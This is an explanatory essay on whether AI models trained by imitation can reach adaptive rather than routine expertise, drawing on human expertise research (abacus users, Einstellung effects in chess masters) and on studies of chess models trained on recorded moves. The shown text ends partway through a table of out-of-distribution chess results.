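# Can AI Models Trained by Imitation Reach Adaptive Rather Than Routine Expertise?

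## Routine expertise, adaptive expertise and training by imitation

Expertise researchers distinguish routine from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise is fast, accurate and automatic performance that holds only while the materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive expertise adds an understanding of why a procedure works, so the expert can change it or invent a new one when conditions change.

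Psychologists first drew the distinction between routine and adaptive expertise for people, starting with children. It now bears on artificial intelligence because much of a chatbot's training is imitation, in which developers adjust the model to make a record of what people wrote or did more probable. Imitation can clearly produce fluent performance, but it is much less clear whether it can also produce skill that survives a change of conditions. The question is also hard to isolate because most leading models go through reward training as well, in which the model makes attempts and the training reinforces those that score well.

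### From repeating a procedure to understanding it

The terms "routine expertise" and "adaptive expertise" come from two Japanese developmental psychologists. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) asked how people who repeat a procedure come to understand it, and why some never do. Hatano and Inagaki (1986) is a reprint of the essay in a book on children and education in Japan.

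Hatano and Inagaki observed that people do well in a familiar setting with procedural knowledge alone, knowing only which step comes next and how to carry it out. These people may lack conceptual knowledge, an understanding of what the procedure acts on. This is hard to notice in routine work, so Hatano and Inagaki gave signs to look for. Someone who understands a procedure can explain why it works. Someone who cannot put the reason into words may still show understanding by judging which variants are appropriate, or by modifying the procedure when the constraints change. Conceptual knowledge may also enable a person to invent new procedures and predict what will happen in unfamiliar cases. Without it, a person whose usual method stops working can only use trial and error and small adjustments.

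Hatano and Inagaki's example of an adaptive expert is a farmer. Crops and weather differ from year to year, and a farmer who starts with conventional methods sees the effects of these differences and gradually learns a good deal about plants. When the weather turns unusual or a disease appears, the farmer can work out what to change. Their routine expert is an amateur gardener who has grown Saint Paulia flowers many times by following instructions, in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically. The flowers grow, but the gardener doesn't know which conditions suit the plant best or what the fertiliser contains. Both examples are illustrations rather than findings. Hatano and Inagaki thought it "likely" that farmers learn this way and "supposed" that many gardeners do not.

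They had data on routine expertise from Hatano's own studies of the abacus. Practised users learn to calculate without the abacus by picturing the beads and moving them in their minds. After thousands of hours of practice, the best of them could repeat a series of 15 digits, forwards or backwards. Their span for letters of the alphabet or names of fruit was still the ordinary one of about seven items. Hatano (1988) later called the skill a case of routine expertise in the subtitle of *Becoming an Expert in Mental Abacus Operation*.

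Routine experts can still do some new things. Third-grade pupils who took abacus lessons after school became faster and more accurate at written addition and subtraction, and they applied wrong methods less often, but their grasp of the principle behind carrying and borrowing did not improve. The gain came from components that the two skills share, such as single-digit number facts. Experienced readers of Japanese can also infer the meaning of a compound word they have never seen by combining the usual meanings of its characters. Hatano and Inagaki attribute this to well-established patterns of processing that do not require understanding. So success on a new item is weak evidence of adaptive expertise whenever the item breaks down into familiar parts. *Abacus training is linked to better math and memory skills* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which pupils who learned the mental abacus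 did better on mathematics tests than their peers, partly because of stronger number processing, attention and memory. This is an association, and shared components could account for much of it.

Hatano and Inagaki proposed three factors that influence whether a learner develops adaptive or routine expertise. They called these "speculations" because the evidence was so scanty. The first is natural variation in the material. A recipe that asks for two medium onions, finely cut, makes the cook adapt to the onions in the kitchen, while a recipe that fixes both the volume of chopped onion and the chopping machine's setting does not. The second is low stakes. People try variations, often playfully, when nothing depends on the result, but stay with the version they believe is safe when they work for a reward. There was some indirect support for this. College students who expected their translation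 of an English letter to be evaluated spent longer on it and looked up more words, but did less with the expressions that called for inference. The third is a group that values understanding, whose members ask one another why a method is appropriate and accept some loss of efficiency while somebody tries a new one.

Later writers have broadened the term. Grotzer, Forshaw and Gonzalez, in *Developing Adaptive Expertise for Navigating New Terrain*, describe a shift from knowing why established procedures work towards a general ability to gain expertise in new fields. The 1984 sense is narrower and easier to test, because a researcher can change the conditions within the same field and see whether the skill still works.

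### What imitation training does

Hatano and Inagaki assumed that human beings have an intrinsic motivation to understand. Nobody has to assume the same of a model, so if a model trained by imitation acquires anything like conceptual knowledge, the explanation has to lie in the training procedure.

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Training then looks up which word actually followed in the record and computes a loss, the number that the whole process tries to make small:

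loss = −ln p(recorded next word, given the words before it)

If the next word in the record is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the recorded word a probability of 1. An algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss. If this raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.60, the loss falls to about 0.51. Training repeats this for each word in the record.

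The same formula works for data other than words. If a chess position replaces the preceding text and the recorded move replaces the next word, the loss trains a model to play like the people in the record. This method is called behaviour cloning, and the demonstrator is the person or program whose behaviour the model copies. If the model gave a recorded move a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 whether the move was brilliant or a blunder.

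During training, the model always continues from the recorded text, whatever it would have produced itself. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own earlier output, so a small mistake can lead it into situations that the record never covered, where further mistakes become more likely. This problem is familiar in robotics.

### From pretraining to reward training

Developers first apply this loss to a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then collect instructions with suitable responses and fine-tune the model on these worked examples, using the same loss. Both stages are imitation training, but they differ in what the model copies.

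Two further stages use a different signal. In preference tuning, the model receives pairs of responses to the same request, one of which a judge has marked as better, and training makes the better one more likely. In reward training, the model writes its own attempts and receives a score for each. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of these later stages, says that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reward training with a program as the checker (such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer) teaches judgment.

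Unlike imitation, reward training does not use recorded human solutions in its calculation. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one passes the check. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. A simple version of reward training raises the probability of the successful attempt in proportion to its margin over the average, 0.75, and lowers the probability of the others in proportion to their shortfall, 0.25. But if all four attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Verma treats this as a standard obstacle, the cold start, and advises getting as far as possible with imitation before turning to rewards. In practice, then, reward training usually starts from what the model has already learned by imitation.

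The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its training data, code and intermediate versions. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A stage called midtraining added 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further stage trained the model on long documents. The model then went through fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reward training. For the version with 32 billion parameters, the work up to the finished base model took about 47 days and the work after it took about nine. More than four fifths of the time therefore went into imitation, and so did some of the last nine days. Other developers may divide their effort quite differently, and few publish enough for anyone to check.

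The Olmo 3 recipe also blurs the distinctions between base and fine-tuned models and between imitation and reward training. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the "base" model had seen the kind of worked examples normally used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning set also contained synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning. If the model that generated them went through reward training, a model that only copies it can pick up the results of that training.

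### Why copying might stop at the record

The loss measures only how well the model's predictions match the training texts. Suppose ten texts answer a question, and seven give the same wrong answer while three give the correct one. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the correct one 0.3. A model that gives the correct answer 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average loss of 3.23. Training on these texts therefore pulls the model towards giving the wrong answer as often as they do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this effect as "garbage in, garbage out" and cite evidence that language models do repeat errors from their training data.

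Their main result is stronger because it holds even when the training data contain no errors. They turn the model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. No classifier can reliably judge statements about birthdays, because a birthday is one of 365 dates and no pattern links it to the person's name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that closely matches the text it is supposed to imitate will therefore make some false statements. It could avoid every error by always answering "I don't know", but it would then match that text poorly.

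This result has limited relevance to expertise. No rule lets anyone work out a stranger's birthday, so errors about birthdays are weak evidence of whether a model has learned rules where they exist. Kalai and colleagues also give an example where a rule does exist. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. The two models differ in their later training, so the comparison suggests that V3's failure was not inevitable for models with similar earlier training. It does not show how much of the improvement came from training with rewards.

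### Why copying might reach the rule

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made a well-known version of the opposing argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He disputed the premise that learning to predict the next token could never take a model past human performance. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it, he said, as quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*.

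Addition shows how this could work. A model can reach a low loss on a record that contains many sums in two ways. It can store the sums one by one, which is feasible for the 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100 but not for the roughly 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers. Or its parameters can encode the procedure of adding and carrying, which takes very little room and predicts every sum, including those absent from the record. Once a record is varied enough, learning the rule becomes the most compact way to reproduce it. This argument does not require the model to have a motive to understand, and variation plays much the same role in it as the weather does for Hatano and Inagaki's farmer. Hatano and Inagaki also held that a learner can benefit from variations that occur without experiment, so the fact that a model only observes during pretraining does not by itself rule out adaptive expertise.

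In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random strings. These contain no rule, so anything a model retained had to be memorised. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until that capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned general patterns instead. If the figure carries over to larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. They mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about two thousandths of a bit per token. Such a model could not memorise all of its training text, though it may still memorise the passages that recur most often.

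Experiments on small networks differ on how much size affects whether a network memorises or generalises. *Too Big to Think (2025)* found that small models, which lack the capacity to store their training data, had to learn the structure of arithmetic, while larger ones tended to fall back on matching patterns. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition (2026)* also used arithmetic, but found that the amount of training data mattered far more than network size. Increasing the share of examples available for training by 41% halved the time a network took to move from memorising examples to learning the rule, while doubling its width shortened that time only by a factor of 1.2. The two results are compatible if generalisation depends on how far the data exceed the network's capacity to store them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers (2026)* is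 consistent with this explanation. Networks that learned from sequences of more than about 256 different random processes could memorise only some of them, and extrapolation suggests that beyond about 5,000 they would memorise none.

A network can start to learn a general rule before it has memorised its training examples. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization (2026)*, accuracy on unseen examples began to rise while the network was still far from memorising the training set, and the emerging rule seems to have helped it fit those training examples.

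These toy problems have one correct rule and clean data, while human records are more complicated and less clean. The rule that best predicts those records also reflects the habits and shared mistakes of the people who made them. A model that has learned how doctors usually reason has learned something general, but it may fail in the same cases where doctors usually fail.

### Material outside the training data

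A model that has only absorbed habits and a model that has learned the rule perform alike under familiar conditions. Their performance differs on material that is out of distribution, meaning of a kind that the training data did not contain. If the training data contains sums of numbers up to three digits, an unseen three-digit sum is new but still in distribution, while a ten-digit sum is out of distribution. A table of memorised answers fails on both, a routine tuned to three digits solves only the three-digit sum, and the general procedure solves both.

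The boundary between routine and adaptive expertise is harder to draw outside arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues describe out-of-distribution prompts as those that differ substantially from the training data, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They do not say how much difference counts as substantial. A farmer whose thirty seasons included three droughts has a routine for droughts. Similarly, a model trained on trillions of words may already have a learned response to many situations that its users think require improvisation. If its routines cover enough situations, they can pass for adaptive expertise for a long time.

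Sutskever became more cautious. In a second interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in November 2025, he discussed why a model with superhuman results in programming contests might not be a better programmer in general. He compared such a model to a student who sets out to be the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours. The abacus masters could be described in a similar way. He was talking about models that had gone through a great deal of reward training, so imitation may not be the only kind of training that leads to routine expertise. Days later, according to The Decoder (2025), he added that larger models would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing.

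Testing a model for adaptive expertise requires knowing what it has already seen. Contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in the training data, can make recall look like adaptation and distort comparisons between kinds of training. Ettinger and colleagues point to cases where the test had leaked into the data before reward training began, and where meaningless rewards then appeared to work as well as real ones. For their own reward training experiments, they had the full record of training data, so they could remove practice problems that overlapped with the earlier stages. Outside researchers have no such record for most models.

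## Experiments on human experts, and what a fair test of a model needs

Psychologists usually distinguish habit from understanding in people by finding or creating a habit, changing the task so that the habit no longer gives the best answer, and seeing who notices. Researchers can use the same designs to test models. The results from people also provide a baseline, which is lower than one might expect because human experts are often inflexible too.

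### Water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. *The Einstellung Effect* (Futility Closet, 2022) gives a practice problem in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then uses it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B. The same method, B − A − 2C, solved all five practice problems.

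The next two problems could be solved with either the practised method or a shorter one. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the practised method and 23 − 3 both give the right answer. Only the shorter method solved the problem after that. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the practised method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25.

According to the summary in *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80% of the participants missed the short method while the long one still worked, and 64% then failed the problem that required the short one. Only 5% failed it in a control group that skipped the practice problems. This is the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar cue triggers a habitual solution and keeps people from finding a better one, or the only correct one. Researchers have since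 written medical questions for AI models on the same principle.

Luchins remarked that extra practice seemed to make no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Flexibility fell steadily as the number of problems rose.

But five practice problems don't make anyone an expert. Other studies tested experienced people, but Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies took them outside their own field. In one, bridge players played with altered rules. The experts still beat the novices but had more trouble adapting to deep changes in the rules. Bilalić and colleagues argue that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. In another study, bartenders and waitresses judged the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass less accurately than other people, but a better controlled replication found the opposite.

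### Chess masters and the familiar mate

Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested chess players on chess problems. They used the smothered mate, a pattern that all young players learn, in which a player sacrifices the queen to force an enemy piece to block its own king's escape. Their first position allowed a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. They asked players to find the shortest win and set no time limit. In a second version, they moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the mate in three still did. Experts who missed the mate in three in the first version then tried the second. Weaker players tried only the second.

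The table gives the share of each group that found the mate in three. A dash means Bilalić and colleagues report no score for that group on that version.

| Players | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 100% | – |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
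| Class C (average players) | – | 0% |

Every expert who missed the shorter mate found it once the bishop had moved, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures. With the familiar mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar mate lowered performance by about three standard deviations of chess skill. An average player would normally have no chance against somebody that much stronger.

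Lack of effort does not explain the failures either. All the players saw the smothered mate first, and all of them then looked for something shorter. Those who found it took a median of 7 to 10 seconds, and the others gave up after 8 or 9. A later study of eye movements, *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010), found that the first idea draws attention towards information that fits it, even while players believe they are looking for alternatives.

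A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move within five minutes. On the four harder positions, Grand Masters and International Masters found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed the best move found it once the familiar solution was removed. On a fifth, easier position, all the experts succeeded, so the effect depends on how hard the better solution is to find.

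The third experiment tested whether specialists would wrongly reject a standard plan. Twelve specialists in one line of play first saw a position where the plan works, then one where a bishop on a different square rules it out. In the last position the bishop was still on the wrong square, but a knight had also moved, so the plan worked again. Four of the five Grand Masters saw this, but none of the seven weaker specialists did.

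The groups were small, with three to twelve players at each level, and the first experiment used a single position. But in all three experiments the strongest players were the least likely to get stuck, which is evidence against the idea that expertise itself makes people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues attribute the best players' flexibility to their knowledge. In the second experiment, Grand Masters and International Masters spotted the best move immediately about half the time, before noticing the familiar one. Some apparent adaptive expertise may therefore come from knowing more patterns and recalling them easily, and the same could be true of a model.

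### Managers and consultants

Barnett and Koslowski (1997), in *Deep Processing and Expertise*, interviewed restaurant managers, general business consultants, professors of philosophy or social science, and non-business undergraduates. They asked each person how they would handle various problems at a hypothetical restaurant, and coded the answers for quality and for signs of causal reasoning. The consultants had no direct restaurant experience, but they reasoned more about causes than the managers and gave better answers. The professors, who had no business experience, did better than the undergraduates.

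In the journal article that followed, *Adaptive expertise*, Barnett and Koslowski (2002) attribute the consultants' advantage to more theoretical reasoning, which they trace to work experience rather than education. They suggest that the consultants had seen problems that varied in ways that mattered, which is close to Hatano and Inagaki's account of the farmer. *How experts deal with novel situations*, a review of 21 studies by Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014), adds that two professors with experience in restaurant management supplied the study's reference answers. The statistics imply a sample of only about thirty people. Nobody assigned the careers at random, so people who already reason well about causes may be more likely to become consultants.

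The consultants' causal reasoning declined more than the other groups' when the questions turned to rare events, such as the outbreak of war. Barnett and Koslowski take this as evidence that general intelligence is not the whole explanation, since intelligence should have helped with rare events as well. But the other groups had reasoned less about causes to begin with, so they had less room to decline. This problem affects any comparison of declines from different starting levels.

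### Efficiency, innovation and the chance to learn

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) describes expertise along two dimensions. Efficiency is the ability to retrieve the right knowledge quickly and apply it accurately, as a surgeon can after doing the same operation hundreds of times. Innovation is the ability to rearrange one's thinking or surroundings to deal with a new kind of problem, which often means temporarily giving up the fastest method. Routine experts are high on efficiency alone, while adaptive experts are high on both. Schwartz and colleagues think efficiency can help innovation, because routines free attention for the new parts of a problem.

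Accuracy alone does not show where somebody falls on the second dimension. Jóelsdóttir, Sunde and colleagues (2024), in *Routine and Adaptive Experts*, gave 2,216 Danish pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 arithmetic problems that invited shortcuts, such as working out 199 + 323 as 200 + 323 − 1. The researchers classed accurate pupils as routine experts if they never used a shortcut, and as adaptive experts if they used one in at least a third of the tasks. The adaptive experts scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on the national mathematics test. The share of accurate pupils rose up to grade 8, but the share of adaptive experts stopped rising after grade 6.

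Schwartz and colleagues mainly object that most tests are what they call sequestered problem solving, in which people work alone, with no sources and no chance to try an idea and revise it. They argue that a test should instead let people learn something and then measure how well they use it. They call this ability preparation for future learning. In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students planned how to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were unworkable, so by that measure college had taught the students nothing useful. But when the researcher asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked what eagles like to eat and how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems and what had caused the decline.

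A statistics lesson produced a similar result. High school students spent a few hours inventing their own ways to measure how consistent something is, such as a baseball-pitching machine, and then heard a lecture on the standard method. Later they faced a problem with two related variables, which nobody had taught them to handle. Of these students, 34% came up with a workable measure, compared with 12% of students at a leading university who had just finished a semester of statistics. The two groups differed in more than their teaching, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

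Martin and Schwartz (2009), in *Prospective Adaptation in the Use of External Representations*, gave graduate students and undergraduates, none with medical training, a diagnosis task with a lot of information to manage. All the graduate students organised the information on paper or in some other external form before diagnosing any patients. The undergraduates did so only when the experimenters made their usual approach impractical. The preparation took time, but well-structured records led to better choices of diagnosis. Martin and Schwartz call the graduate students' behaviour prospective adaptation and the undergraduates' behaviour fault-driven adaptation, because the undergraduates adapted only after meeting a difficulty. The graduate students had more experience with handling data but not with medicine. The study is correlational, and graduate schools may simply select people who prepare.

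### How new must a situation be?

Researchers have no agreed test of adaptive expertise. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues started from 124 articles on adaptive expertise and adaptive performance and kept the 21 that measured these and what influences them in a realistic setting. Some researchers used a harder version of the training task, some used an exam question on a topic the class had not discussed, and others used ratings by supervisors or by the workers themselves. All of them mentioned change or novelty, but none specified how large the change has to be, or when a situation becomes so new that even an adaptive expert cannot cope. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues ask, for example, whether a doctor who becomes a medical lawyer has shown adaptive expertise. They also acknowledge that the problem is circular, because measuring adaptive expertise requires defining it, and defining it requires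 knowing how different the new situation must be.

How much a test differs from training can reverse a result. In one fire management study, trainees who learned about exceptions to the usual rules of fire behaviour did better than other trainees on exceptions that resembled those in training, but worse on exceptions with no familiar features. Whether teaching exceptions appears to help or harm people's ability to adapt therefore depends on which kind of exception the researcher tests.

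Testing a model on out-of-distribution material has the same difficulty. A tester can still state exactly what has changed and, where possible, use changes of several sizes. Measuring how gradually performance falls as the change grows is more informative than a pass or fail result at one arbitrary size.

### What a fair test of a model needs

Each changed item needs a matched routine version that differs only in the condition that breaks the habit. Bilalić and colleagues did this by moving one bishop. Without the routine version, a failure could come from the change or from general weakness in the subject. The solver must also be good at the routine version, because a model that guesses among four options scores about 25% on both and appears unaffected by the change.

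A fair test also needs evidence that the changed version was absent from training. Psychologists can usually create a habit in the laboratory or rely on one that every participant has, but a model has read far more than any participant. Luchins's jar problems are on the web with their solutions, so a model has probably seen them. Testers can write items after the training cut-off (the date after which nothing entered the training data) and keep them private, or search the training data where the developer has published it. The routine items should be new too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model scores 80% on new routine items and 75% on changed ones. If the tester used old routine items whose answers had leaked into training, the routine score might be 95%, and the drop would look like 20 points instead of 5.

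A human group must also be tested on the same change, because some changed items are harder. Experts' estimates of the difficulty are no substitute. Bilalić and colleagues showed both chess solutions to twelve strong players, who predicted that 74% of Masters would find the mate in three, but only 18% did. The people and the model should work under the same conditions, including the opportunity to learn, which Schwartz and colleagues call for. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, but it can work from a manual, examples or feedback placed in the text it reads. If the human group gets ten minutes with a manual, the model should get the manual too.

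Finally, the tester needs to know how the model was trained to be able to attribute a drop in performance to imitation. The cleanest comparison is to test one model on the same items before and after reward training. The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 make this possible, but for most commercial models outsiders see only the final version.

### Measuring the drop

The measure itself is a subtraction:

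drop = accuracy on routine items − accuracy on changed items

The test then has to compare the model's drop with the human drop on the same items. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Routine items | Changed items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| People | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The model scores higher than the people on both versions, so it is the better choice for these tasks. But its score fell by 20 points and theirs by 10, which cut its lead from 15 points to 5. The people's drop is a rough estimate of how much harder the changed items are, and the model's additional 10-point drop suggests that it relied more than they did on conditions staying the same. If a further change caused the same two drops again, the people would lead by 60% to 55%.

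Whether the model or the people show the larger drop can depend on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of routine accuracy. Suppose that another model falls from 90% to 72% while people fall from 50% to 38%, again with invented numbers. The model loses more points, 18 against 12, but it keeps 80% of its routine accuracy, while the people keep 76%. As with the restaurant consultants, a higher starting score leaves more points to lose. A test should therefore report all four accuracies and, ideally, include people whose routine scores are close to the model's.

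The number of items also matters. If each of the four percentages in the table came from 100 independent answers, the standard error of the 10-point gap between the drops would be about 8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers each, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. Matched pairs usually reduce this error, but collecting many answers from the same few people increases it.

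How good a model's result looks also depends on which human group it is compared with. In the second chess experiment, the implied drop was 8 points for Grand Masters and International Masters, 31 for Masters and 65 for Candidate Masters. A model with a drop of 60 points would be slightly less prone to the Einstellung effect than Candidate Masters, who are experts by ordinary standards, but would still be far from adaptive expertise.

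## Chess models trained on recorded moves

In *Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) imagined a game of chess in which the king can move two squares instead of one. They predicted that a human expert would adapt to the new rule, while a chatbot would probably struggle because its training data does not include this version of chess.

Cash and Oppenheimer start from how people learn. A pianist learns notes, then chords, then sonatas, so the complex skill rests on simpler ones that an expert can go back to when something changes. They think a chatbot mainly stores which words tend to occur together, so it can handle complex tasks without having the simple skills underneath. Their example is that ChatGPT could solve undergraduate mathematics problems but often failed at simple addition. Their article is a commentary, and they did not test the two-square king on people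 or chatbots. They also expected chatbots to pass tests of this kind before long.

The prediction covers both following the rules in unfamiliar conditions and choosing good moves there, and a model can have one ability without the other. Chess is convenient for measuring both because a simple program can check whether a move is legal and a chess engine (a program that plays much better than any person) can judge how good it is. Researchers can also train a small model only on recorded moves, which lets them attribute the results to imitation.

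### Outplaying the players in the record

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained by imitation can sometimes play better than its demonstrators, so it is worth asking whether such a model can also adapt. They trained three models on games from Lichess, a free chess site. The first was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. A rating estimates a player's strength from results, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them, counting a draw as half a win. The models learned only by predicting the next character in the written list of moves, and were not given the board, the players' ratings or the rules.

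The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating.

The improvement depends on how the program picks a move from the model's probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has one best move and six plausible mistakes. Each player in the record finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each mistake 10% of the time. A model that has learned the record perfectly gives the moves these same probabilities. If the program draws a move at random according to them, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as the players did.

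A setting called the temperature changes how often the program plays each move. The formula usually raises each move's probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities are squared, and the best move rises from 40% to 73%. At 0.25 it reaches 98%, and close to zero the program always plays it. This works like a vote among the recorded players, because they make different mistakes but often choose the same best move.

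Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting where all the players face the same positions, a model must have its temperature lowered to outperform the best player it learned from. Otherwise its average result equals the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's. The measurements on real games agree with this. When they lowered the temperature of the weakest model almost to zero, the share of its moves that matched the engine's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players usually play reasonable moves and occasionally make a serious blunder.

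Voting does not help when people make the same mistake. If 60% of the players in the invented example instead chose one tempting move and 40% chose the best one, the model would play the tempting move every time and do worse than the players. Most of the Masters in Bilalić's experiment missed the shorter mate, so a model that copied them and always chose the most likely move would presumably never find it.

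Zhang and colleagues offer a related explanation for the third model. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not simply a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They also found less variety in the moves of the 1500 dataset, at least in positions common enough to compare.

A new rule allowing the king to move two squares shows the other limit. In ordinary games the king moves two squares only when castling, so a model trained on those games gives nearly all other two-square king moves a probability close to zero, and lowering the temperature reduces it further. Better play in familiar positions therefore does not show that the model can use a new rule. Zhang and colleagues say they have evidence of removing errors, but not of new abstract reasoning.

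But the models did more than pick the move played most often in each position. After about move 16, most positions in the data occurred only once, so there were no move counts to compare. To play sensibly there, a model has to apply regularities it learned from other positions. This is generalisation, but to new examples of a familiar kind.

### Combining what different experts know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguished three ways a model can do better than its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned small language models only to imitate what these experts wrote.

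In skill denoising, the experts make independent errors and the model averages them out, as in the chess example. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. In skill selection, each expert knows one area and writes mostly about it. The model can then follow the expert who knows each subject, even if the others share a misconception. Both mechanisms assume the test questions are of a kind that occurred in training.

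Skill generalisation is tested with questions that need two facts no single expert knows together. One expert might know which town a person was born in, for example, and another which country the town belongs to. The model was trained on 80,000 two-step facts that a single expert could supply, and it could recall nearly all the separate facts. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed between experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the task into skill selection, because some expert can answer each half.

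So the model usually failed to combine two facts it had, unless it worked in steps. The framework of Abreu and colleagues also does not capture what they call skill discovery. That seems to include inventing new procedures, which Hatano and Inagaki expected of adaptive experts.

### Unfamiliar boards under the usual rules

The most direct test of a chess model outside its training data comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They used behaviour cloning to train a model with about 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, on positions from Lichess games. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds on a typical position, and the highest-scoring move became the training target. The model received each position as a line of text listing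 the pieces and whose turn it was, and chose among 1,968 possible moves. Nothing stopped it from choosing an illegal move, and a typical position has only about 30 legal ones, so a random guess would almost always be illegal.

Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed every position in which one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The filter removed about 2.5 million of 528 million positions and ensured that no such positions remained in the training data.

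The model was tested on two familiar sets of boards and six unfamiliar ones. Nearly all the sets had about 1,000 boards. One set used Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, subject to some restrictions. Another shuffled them without the restrictions. In the most extreme set, White had two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights in random places, and Black had only a king.

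The table shows how often the model's move was legal, how often it matched Stockfish's move, and how often it was among Stockfish's top three. The last column leaves out boards with fewer than three legal moves.

| Boards | Legal move | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Familiar: puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
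| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

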